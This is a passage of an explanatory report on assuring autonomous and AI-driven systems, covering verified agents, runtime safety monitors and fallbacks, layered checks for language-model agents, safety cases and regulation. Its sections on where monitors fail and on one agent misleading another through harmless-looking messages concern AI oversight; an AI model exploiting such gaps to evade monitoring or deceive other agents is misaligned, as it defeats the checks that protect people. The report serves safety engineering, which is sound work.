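Fisher, Dennis and Webster found bugs this way in an agent that controlled a simulated satellite. If a broken fuel line had knocked the satellite off its path and an order to move arrived during the recovery, the agent could try to reach two places at once. They also proved that an agent flying a simulated aircraft followed three of Britain's rules of the air: turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and never taxi without clearance.

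Translating rules into logic can show that they conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on while turning near an aerodrome has to go right under the head-on rule and left under the aerodrome rule. A pilot would resolve this without much thought, but a programmer has to decide which rule takes priority. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) adds that some passages in the rules of the air can be read in several ways.

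These proofs cover the agent's decisions, not their results. The basic requirement in Fisher, Dennis and Webster's scheme is that the agent never intends a course of action it believes will eventually lead to something bad. They compare this to how we judge people, whom we generally consider safe if they use what they know to competently choose the safest option they can see. Separating decisions from results would help an accident investigator tell whether the agent had bad information or made a bad choice.

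Verification would not have helped the clinic that ran out of blood, because a fully verified stock drone could still have believed that the clinic was well supplied. Engineers would need separate evidence that the drone's beliefs are accurate.

### Breaking a rule to avoid a collision

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that engineers can check each with suitable methods:

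| Layer | What it does | In an unmanned aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot |
| Rules | Follows set rules in situations that designers anticipated | Rules of the air |
| Principles | Applies priorities when no rule fits, or when following one would be worse than breaking it | Airmanship |

Engineers can analyse the reactions layer mathematically and test it in simulation. The other two layers can consist of explicit statements, which suit model checking.

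Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a small principles layer for an unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent follows the rule and turns right, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The agent's own library contains only plans that obey the rules, and it has now tried the one that applies. Only then does it ask an external planner for more, and the planner labels each new plan with the concerns it might violate. The concerns have ranks, and a higher number means a more serious violation:

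| Plan | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right | 2 |
| Return to base | Avoiding collisions with aircraft | 4 |
| Make an emergency landing | Staying above 500 feet, avoiding objects on the ground, avoiding collisions with aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

The agent compares plans by the most serious concern first, so it turns left. The other aircraft matches this turn too. Both remaining plans risk a mid-air collision, but landing also violates two lesser concerns. The agent therefore returns to base, which works.

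The model checker then explored every order in which the plans might succeed or fail, allowing the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any point. It proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took under half a minute and covered 54 states. Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would work on larger problems.

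The proof also depends heavily on the labels and the ranks. The prototype used hand-written plans for each scenario instead of a real planner. If a real planner labelled a route over a crowded beach as harmless, the agent could choose that route without violating any property the checker had proved. The ranking ignores probability, so a slight risk of hitting an aircraft counts the same as a near certainty of hitting one.

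The ranks themselves can be wrong. In another scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards another aircraft with people on board. The paper's text ranks hitting the other aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed code lists the four ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. An agent with the reversed ranks would go straight on, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy. People therefore have to check the policy another way, such as by working through cases. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes using an emergency landing as one such case.

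### Remote Agent

In the 1990s, NASA tried model checking on Remote Agent, goal-directed software that ran as an experiment on the probe Deep Space 1. Its planner turned mission goals into a series of tasks, its Executive carried them out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they checked parts of the Executive.

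Their first check, in 1997, covered the code that stops tasks from interfering with each other, for example when one task needs a camera on and another needs it off. A task must lock a setting like this before changing it. The team spent roughly 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and then checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked setting changes unexpectedly, every task that relies on it must stop.

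The checker led them to five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the software do some work twice. The Executive's developers agreed that testing would probably have missed them. One error involved a process that looked for changes, found none and went to sleep. If a change came after the process looked but before it went to sleep, the process missed it.

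Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, after Remote Agent had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, the Executive stopped. Two of its processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of gap between looking and sleeping, in a part of the Executive written after the 1997 check. The deadlock had not shown up in more than 300 hours of system testing on the ground because it required very unlikely timing.

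The mission's engineers found the fault the same day, and later that week Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run. Meanwhile, Havelund and colleagues set out to find the fault independently over a weekend. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another modelled part of that code and found the deadlock with a model checker.

This is good evidence that model checking finds timing errors that testing misses, but much weaker evidence about goal-directed choices. The team checked how the Executive ran its tasks, not whether the planner had chosen sensible ones, and they checked only the parts of the Executive's code that they had modelled.

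### Why this doesn't work for a language model

A language model has no plan library, so a checker has no list of conditions and steps to go through. The model can write out a plan, but that text is not a program that determines what it does next. There are also too many possible inputs to check them all. If a model distinguishes 50,000 word fragments, a sequence of ten can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, and agents often work from sequences of many thousands. Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose agents with explicit reasons partly because the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque.

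*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving executive decisions to components with explicit rules. A language model could propose plans, like the external planner in the collision example, and a small verified agent could choose between them. This helps only if the labels the agent uses to compare plans are reliable. If the language model judges its own plans, the proof depends on that unproved judgement. The labels are much more reliable if separate software calculates whether a route stays in the corridor and leaves enough battery, but that software already does most of what a monitor would do.

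### A simple system that can take over

Besides relying on checks, Remote Agent's designers made it possible to disable the whole experiment with a single command, either from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, generalizes this approach. It combines a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple recovery controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them.

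The engineers first work out the set of states from which the recovery controller can always keep the system safe. Call this set *R*. The monitor then applies a switching condition at regular intervals:

*If anything the complex controller could do before the next check might take the system outside R, switch now.*

If the system starts in *R* and the monitor doesn't switch, the system must still be in *R* at the next check. If the monitor does switch, the system is in *R* at that moment, and the recovery controller can keep it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check, however the complex controller works, so that controller could be a language model or even a random number generator. The reasoning holds only if the sensors are accurate enough, the engineers calculated *R* correctly, and the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller all work.

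The standards body ASTM International published a version of this idea for unmanned aircraft in 2017. In the 2021 edition, *ASTM F3269-21*, a safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is malfunctioning or "driving the system to an unsafe state", the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. The standard presents this as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance, which is evidence from the development process. Its worked examples include a ground-collision avoidance system and an autopilot that uses machine learning.

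With this design, if a crash would be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the most rigorous development, while the planner can be developed less rigorously. EASA's rule against sharing assurance between items applies inside an AI/ML constituent, so a conventional monitor outside the constituent might let an applicant use a learned planner that EASA would otherwise reject. EASA would still have to agree that the monitor and planner are independent. If both get their position from the same faulty receiver, the monitor will not detect the error.

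NASA and the FAA sought industry research on alternative ways to assure safety, and *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* reports a case study on a proposed electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Ancel (2024) describes tests on small drones in which the protective software ran independently of an unassured autopilot. The software could start an emergency action automatically or through the pilot.

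### How early the monitor must switch

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace. The recovery controller's job is to brake to a hover. The distance it needs is:

*d = vt + v²/2a + e*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before braking starts, *a* is the braking rate and *e* is the possible error in the drone's position. Take a delay of one second, which covers the time between checks and the switch itself, braking at 4 m/s² and a position error of 5 metres:

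| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Position error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 5 m | 27.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 50 m | 5 m | 75 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 112.5 m | 5 m | 147.5 m |

These figures are too optimistic because they assume the planner holds a steady speed until the switch. Nobody has verified the planner, so the engineers must assume it does the worst thing the drone is capable of. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, the drone covers 21 metres, reaches 22 m/s and needs 60.5 metres to brake, so the monitor must switch at 86.5 metres. If a tailwind also reduces the braking rate to 3 m/s², the switching distance rises to about 107 metres, compared with 50 metres if the engineers had considered only the original braking distance.

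With a safety margin of 107 metres on every side of a square delivery zone 400 metres across, the drone can fly at 20 m/s in any direction in only about 22% of the zone. The monitor can recover some of this space by calculating the margin from the drone's speed towards the edge, so that a drone flying slowly or parallel to the edge can go closer. Better sensors and faster switching also help. But a monitor that guarantees safety will sometimes interrupt a flight that would have been fine, and if this happens often, customers will want looser limits.

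### Probabilities for language-model agents

Plans that a language model writes can go wrong in ways that a braking calculation doesn't cover. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that one check cannot be enough, because the information needed to judge an agent's safety arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 3 pm, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and disturb nobody during rest periods. The robot's plan then has to pass through three layers of checks:

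- The user layer compares the plan with the request and the care home's policies before the robot does anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the operating domain. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

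Each layer relies on the guarantee of the one before it, and each guarantee holds with a given probability. Suppose the three layers work correctly in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs. Their failure rates add up to 5 + 10 + 8 = 23%, so at least 77% of runs are safe, however the failures overlap. A more precise method is to measure each layer only on runs that the earlier layers handled correctly, then multiply the success rates. With Bensalem and colleagues' illustrative figures, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%.

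Even at 86%, one run in seven breaks at least one guarantee. If the robot made ten independent rounds a day, only about one day in five would pass without a violation. To guarantee that 99.9% of runs are safe by the simpler method, the three failure rates could add up to no more than 0.1%.

The paper also gives an intermediate formula, which adds back the chance that two layers fail together, and calls the result a lower bound. This is a mistake, because the formula counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. In the paper's own example, the formula gives 83.0%, while an exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6%, so a certificate guaranteeing at least 83% would be false.

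Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification, not yet certificates, mainly because nobody knows how to measure the probabilities properly. Ordinary statistics assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. If the same language model works in several layers, one misunderstanding can make them all fail. An error of four percentage points in the middle figure alone would lower the 86% to 82%. If the supplier replaces the model, the measurements have to start again.

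The guarantees have also not been proved to weaken gradually as conditions drift from those in the tests. To prove this, engineers need to measure the drift. They can measure changes in light levels or speed, but Bensalem and colleagues say that no adequate measure exists for the difference between what a plan means and what it should mean. The scheme also does not cover several agents working together, where one may mislead another through messages that each look harmless.

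### Where monitors fail

A monitor needs a measurement that changes early enough for it to act. A drone's distance to a fence, for example, shrinks steadily as the drone approaches. But when the kitchen robot throws away a hearing aid wrapped in a tissue, its speed, grip and position are all normal. Engineers can look for a substitute measurement, such as weight, and forbid the robot to throw away any tissue that is heavier than a tissue should be. This rule would save the hearing aid but not a contact lens, and it would also stop the robot from throwing away apple cores wrapped in tissues. Someone also has to think of hearing aids before they can come up with the rule.

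Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions, as with the agent that could both read customer records and send email. A monitor that keeps a record of past actions can stop the kitchen robot from using an acid descaler until the robot has rinsed off the bleach, provided someone has given the monitor a rule against combining the two. Thirty permitted actions make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and nobody will examine all of them for a kitchen robot. The owner may also have used bleach before going out, which the robot's record would not include.

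Repeating one permitted action can be just as harmful. If the stock drone may collect up to two units of blood from a clinic on each visit, three visits can empty a clinic that holds six. Setting a minimum for the clinic's remaining stock would prevent this. Where engineers can choose, they should limit the resulting state as well as the action.

The Simplex argument also depends on there being a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a level crossing, and a drone can usually land. But an aircraft over an ocean may be hours from a runway, and a pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure can't switch off. In such cases, the recovery controller must keep the system operating safely for a long time, which is itself demanding.

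In a small aircraft, a goal-directed planner could manage the flight, and Garmin Autoland, which authorities have already examined, might serve as the scripted fallback. The monitor would have to switch to Autoland while the aircraft still had enough fuel to reach an airport on Autoland's list, possibly an hour or more before anything looked wrong. After the switch, the aircraft would have all of Autoland's limits.

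Landing the stock drone protects people on the ground but may not help a patient waiting for blood. A complete fallback would also need a dispatcher and a van, and the monitor would have to call them early enough for the van to get through traffic.

Enforcing a limit can sometimes cause an accident. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a failing drone that can either cross a geofence (an electronic boundary) around unpopulated land or stay on its own side and crash into a populated area. The drone should warn air traffic control and cross, but a monitor that only enforces the fence would make it crash in the populated area. Engineers could instead give the recovery controller a short list of outcomes to avoid, worst first, with hitting people at the top and crossing the fence near the bottom. Choosing among a handful of emergency actions is about as large a problem as the one Dennis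 and colleagues checked in 54 states, so engineers could verify the recovery controller's choices even if they could never verify the planner's.

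## Safety cases, monitoring in service and changes after approval

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can be of different kinds, such as verification of a recovery controller, thousands of simulated trips and a trial of remote operators, and the applicant has to show that together they support that conclusion. An authority or an independent assessor then looks for flaws in the argument.

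### A case for a shuttle

The writer of a safety case starts with one broad claim and splits it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and the assumptions are whatever the argument relies on without proof.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, at up to 30 km/h. Its broad claim is that the shuttle will injure people no more often than a careful bus driver would. A very short safety case might look like this:

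| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects people in its path | It missed none of 20,000 people in recordings from the route | The route and the people on it stay much as they were in the recordings (most likely to fail) |
| If detection fails, a separate monitor brakes | The monitor braked in all 3,000 track tests | The monitor and the detector don't miss the same people |
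| The shuttle can stop within 13 metres | Brake tests and a calculation | The road always allows braking at 4 m/s² |
| The shuttle stops running in fog and heavy rain | Tests of its weather sensors | No other weather matters |

Neither of the first two claims is enough on its own. By the rule of three, a detector that missed none of 20,000 people could still miss as many as one in about 6,700. If 200 people a day step into the shuttle's path, it could miss one every 33 days. The monitor could fail once in 1,000 times, so if its failures are independent of the detector's, both would fail together about once in 90 years. If both use the same camera, they could fail together nearly as often as every 33 days.

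The third assumption will fail on some autumn mornings, when wet leaves allow braking at only 2 m/s² and the shuttle needs about 21 metres to stop. The company can measure grip and slow the shuttle down, but it has much less control over the first assumption. The hospital might open a new entrance, or roadworks might make patients with walking frames cross the road where nobody crossed before. The 20,000 recordings would then no longer represent conditions on the street, even though the shuttle hadn't changed.

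An assessor should also look for missing claims. This safety case makes no claim about passengers, but a monitor that brakes hard for every plastic bag will knock over people standing inside the vehicle, even though it protects pedestrians.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for judging such arguments. It lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must cover and mistakes that developers commonly make, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a minimum mileage or prescribe sensors. An assessor who worked through the list would soon notice that the shuttle argument omits passengers. Developers must also link their claims to measurements taken in service, called safety performance indicators. The shuttle company could count how often the shuttle first detects someone less than 13 metres ahead.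 If the count passes a set threshold, the first claim is in doubt even if the shuttle has hurt nobody.

A safety case can satisfy UL 4600 and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the standard doesn't fix how much risk is acceptable. Companies can also ignore the standard where no law requires it. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US congressional committee that conforming to the industry's own best practices was "the only viable way to get safety". Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he has an interest in the matter.

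### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving that require a safety case in any country that applies them. Under these rules, the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, lists more specific duties, including that the system's driving must not cause a collision and that the system must try to reduce the severity of any unavoidable collision. The draft set no numerical thresholds for any of these requirements.

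Whether the shuttle performs as well as a careful driver depends on the reaction time assumed for the driver. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of the shuttle, which is travelling at 30 km/h and needs 16 metres to stop on that stretch of road, so it hits the child. At the same speed, a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 13 metres and misses the child, but one who takes a second and a half to react needs over 17 metres and hits the child. The shuttle is therefore worse than the first driver and no worse than the second, and both are plausible models of a careful driver.

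In May, Britain proposed guidance that would require the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies the standard, either by using a model driver or by describing good behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to address C&C driver provision* (2026). The company whose shuttle is under examination would therefore make the first choice of model. Industry and consumer groups both object to the standard's vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained to the American regulator that nobody can currently quantify the standard. Consumer Reports (2026) told the same regulator that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

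An authority examines the manufacturer before it examines the vehicle. Each manufacturer must run a safety management system, which sets out the procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last vehicle leaves service. Auditors check that the system exists and works. For the shuttle, they might ask who is told about a new hospital entrance and whether that person can stop the service. The Alliance noted that the January draft didn't set how often audits take place or clearly specify what qualifications auditors need.

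The manufacturer must then show that its tests are credible. Most of the evidence will come from simulation, since a computer can run a million crossings overnight, but simulated pedestrians who always look before crossing would make even an unsafe shuttle appear safe. The rules therefore require evidence that the simulator matches reality, as well as tests on tracks and real roads. The draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation, which the Alliance considered excessive. Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises is less strict in places. Manufacturers should test with a representative range of users, not only engineers, but the laboratories do not need formal accreditation.

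The safety case has three parts: a description of the system and its operating domain, an account of how the design keeps risk down, and the claims, arguments and evidence. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests, though under the draft each country decides whether to do so. The assessor may pick scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it. If the system crashes during testing and the manufacturer's analysis shows that the system contributed, the proposed guidance calls for evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with the cause before approval.

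After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report to the authorities. According to Consumer Reports, the draft required prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on trends. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. The Alliance objected that the injury threshold, which counts any injury that gets "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. The European Commission suggested guidance under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not always have to find something to correct. This guidance appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend guidance on continuous improvement processes* (2026).

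### Why the rules don't rely on a driving test

Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). A fixed test works for a seat belt because a belt that holds a dummy in one 50 km/h crash will probably hold it in the next. A driving system, however, might pass 50 published scenarios because its developers tuned it to them. Secret scenarios would help, but there would still be far fewer of them than situations on a road.

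Operating domains also differ. A motorway lorry and a hospital shuttle have few hazards in common, so a single test for both would not examine either very well. A safety case for the shuttle can concentrate on the hospital entrance. It can also combine evidence that no single test produces, as the shuttle's case does with its detector and monitor.

A regulator that relies on safety cases gives up the certainty of a repeatable test, such as a crash test, because two competent assessors may read the same safety case and disagree. This is a legal problem in the United States, where federal vehicle standards must be objective. The Alliance quotes the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, as writing that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist". If that is right, a numerical test today would mostly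 measure what is easy to measure. It would be better to keep the safety case and add pass-or-fail tests for the few things that have clear answers, such as whether a vehicle stops for a child at a given distance.

### One text with different legal force

The UN forum adopted nearly the same technical requirements twice, under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case before sale. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulations under this agreement bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. A shuttle that Germany approves would therefore not need a second approval in Japan. The regulation can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

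Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It has no force in any country until that country writes its own rule based on it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members are expected to begin that process and to explain in writing if they can't adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect, so nobody in government has to read a safety case before the shuttle carries passengers. NHTSA has instead begun updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management and safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

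China has moved faster to a binding rule. In August 2026 its industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers cars, buses and lorries at SAE Levels 3 and 4 but not automated parking. Manufacturers must have safety procedures throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, track and road tests. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. China's delegate had told the UN drafters in January that the national rule built on their text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's rule therefore seems to specify more of what the UN text leaves to the safety case.

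These rules cover only driving, so a planner that decides which patients to collect first would need its own safety case, and no UN guidance explains how to write one.

### Losing the freeway

An authority can withdraw part of a permission after granting it, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several cars had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which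 did not yet have a fix.

A safety case for Waymo's freeway service would depend on a claim that its cars recognise a closed road. Several cars made the same mistake, which suggests a fault in the shared software rather than a single bad sensor. California removed the part of the operating domain where the claim had failed and left the rest, which is sensible if the fault is confined to freeways. City streets also have cones and police officers, though traffic there is slower. An authority that lets the cars keep driving on those streets is accepting some evidence that they handle cones and officers better there.

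Waymo's crash statistics could not have given this warning, because the events involved no crash. Regulators are looking for measurements that would. In October, the European Commission presented the UN drafters with research based on recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both would be useful indicators for ordinary driving, but neither would flag a car that enters an empty closed lane, because there is no vehicle close ahead. A company would have to anticipate entries into closed roads and count them directly.

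The Commission has also proposed that manufacturers keep an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Waymo could stop freeway rides fairly easily because passengers could still travel on surface streets. If a hospital depended on the shuttle, the plan would have to include buses and drivers.

### Approving changes before they happen

Companies fix most software faults with updates, but an update may invalidate the approval. A company may leave a known fault in place for months if every change needs a new review, but if no change does, the product in use will soon differ from the one the authority approved.

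The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, first finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

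The maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on scans from new hospitals. The protocol could reserve 2,000 scans that are never used in training, and allow a release only if the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. The maker might note in the risk assessment that the software could improve on new scanners but get worse on old ones, and so set a separate limit for each in the protocol. The maker could not release a version that finds only 91% of the strokes without a new submission to the FDA.

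It is harder to say whether a plan could cover replacing a base model, the general-purpose model that a company builds its product on. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific, few enough to review, and possible to verify, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan might meet these conditions for a narrow job. If the software only copies drug doses from doctors' notes into a table, the maker can prepare 10,000 notes with known doses and run any new model on them. But the new model might guess the dose in an illegible note where the old one left a blank. The test set would need plenty of illegible notes, and the protocol would have to count a confident guess as worse than a blank.

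For a goal-directed system, the plan fails at the risk assessment. A software agent might arrange a patient's discharge by booking transport, ordering medicines and telling the family. There is no set of correct answers to test it against, and the maker can't describe the risks of a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. A more capable model may also attempt things the old one never tried, such as ringing the pharmacy to change a prescription, and tests designed around the old model's mistakes would miss this. A maker could restrict the agent's permissions so tightly that any model would be acceptable, but then the safety argument would rest on those limits and the plan would add little. Without such limits, a new base model seems to need assessment as a new device.

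Carmakers face the same question. Japan has asked the UN drafters to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, so replacing the model replaces the whole driving system. The Netherlands proposed in October that authorities audit a company's AI management system, covering its data, testing and change control, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. This goes further than the FDA's plans, because the authority would approve the company's process for making changes without seeing a list of them. It could work for small retraining runs, but with a new end-to-end model the authority would have to rely on that process when earlier evidence is least useful.

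### Who checks the argument?

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer chooses the claims, the argument and the evidence, and has a strong incentive to choose favourable ones. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The two safeguards that defenders cite have both failed before: review by assessors, which is meant to find gaps before approval, and reports from service, which are meant to expose any gaps the assessors miss.

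In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared its recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ, the company acting as the project's independent adviser, had failed to do that job properly.

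Reporting failed after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The case also suggests that some fixed rules are worth having. The draft UN rules would require a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise, which would have kept the Cruise car where it was. The Alliance questioned whether help would always arrive quickly enough for vehicles to wait.

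These failures suggest that assessors and reports work only when the assessor or regulator has information the developer didn't select. California learned enough about Cruise to act within weeks, and in Waymo's case the highway patrol was presumably a witness, so the state didn't have to rely on the company's account. The new rules only partly meet this condition. They let the assessor choose confirmatory scenarios, which is a real power if the country uses it. But the January draft didn't specify whether the person who reviews the safety case on the manufacturer's behalf must come from outside the company, and the Alliance wants to allow insiders. Britain has since pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

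The Alliance also argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN text expects, and concludes that the United States shouldn't require review before deployment. It may well be right that authorities lack this capacity now, but that is at least as good a reason to hire people who can assess safety cases, or to approve only systems simple enough for current staff to assess.

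Consumer Reports wants companies to state in crash reports how many miles the system drove, whether it had left its operating domain and whether a remote operator was helping. Mileage matters because ten crashes in a million miles is a much higher rate than ten in a hundred million. NHTSA is seeking to renew its crash-reporting rules in a lighter form, which it says focuses on the information most critical to safety.

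A useful assessor of the shuttle would spend less time on the 20,000 recordings and more time at the hospital, watching where people cross and asking the building manager what will change next year. The company could have done this too, but it had already recorded an assumption that the route would stay the same.

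## Granting authority in stages, as people are licensed

Doctors pass examinations and spend years working under supervision rather than presenting a safety case, and they do more on their own as their supervisors come to trust them. Pilots progress in a similar way. In the United States, a student pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, and can earn a private licence after about 40 hours in the air, but normally needs 1,500 hours before taking command of an airliner.

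Societies license people in stages because nobody can list everything a doctor or a pilot will have to do. Nobody can list everything a goal-directed system will have to do either, so some researchers and regulators would also give these systems authority gradually, with close supervision at first and less as evidence builds up.

### Examinations, trials and shadow operations

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed one version in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019), which starts from the tests that human drivers and pilots take. An authority would have to adapt those tests. An eyesight test for drivers may check only whether someone can read a number plate at a distance, because the examiner can assume that a person who sees a child will recognise a child. A car's software can fail to recognise a child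 even in a sharp camera image, so the car's eyesight test would also have to cover recognition, including in rain, at dusk and with the child half hidden behind a van.

A proposal called dynamic certification borrows from drug approval. The FDA first allows a new drug only in small, closely watched trials, and permits wider use as the evidence improves. Under dynamic certification, an authority would approve a system for particular pairs of use and context, such as delivering parcels in a business park, and add or remove pairs as it learned more. There are three stages, and a system can move back as well as forward:

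- Early-phase testing happens in the laboratory, partly on mathematical models, while changes to the design are still cheap.
- In transitional testing, the system works in real surroundings under heavy supervision, and testers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
- In confirmatory testing, the system works under monitoring, with no restrictions beyond those in its certificate. Testers measure its reliability and look for cases where it follows its design but does something users don't want.

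In the proposal's example, a delivery drone shares a district with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio connection, it must land where it is, possibly in the robot's way. Suppose each trip crosses 20 blocks, with a 1% chance of losing the connection over each. The drone will have to land early on about 18% of trips. If there is a 5% chance that the robot comes to the same spot while the drone is down, about 0.9% of trips end in a collision. In a district with better reception, where the chance of losing the connection is 0.1% per block, collisions fall to about 0.1% of trips. An authority willing to accept one collision in 500 trips could approve deliveries in the second district now and wait for better radios in the first.

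This works for the parcel drone because someone can list its uses. For the kitchen robot, the list of pairs would have the same gaps as the list of tasks. Confirmatory testing would at least target the right kind of error, since a robot that throws away a hearing aid may be doing what its designers intended. The comparison with drugs is also weaker because the tablets in the last trial contain the same compound as those in the first, while developers will probably want to change an AI system after every stage. Each change weakens the earlier evidence.

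EASA's 2026 draft allows for a more cautious first step. According to mefby, systems could gather real-world data in "shadow operations". Typically, the system gets the same live information as the people doing the job and makes its own decisions, but nobody acts on them. Engineers compare the two sets of decisions afterwards. This would suit a cockpit aid such as FOR-DEC AI, which organises information and compares options for the crew. AVweb lists it among ten finalists, chosen by EASA from 50 entries, for a competition in September 2026. Such an aid could work through hundreds of real diversions without any crew seeing its advice.

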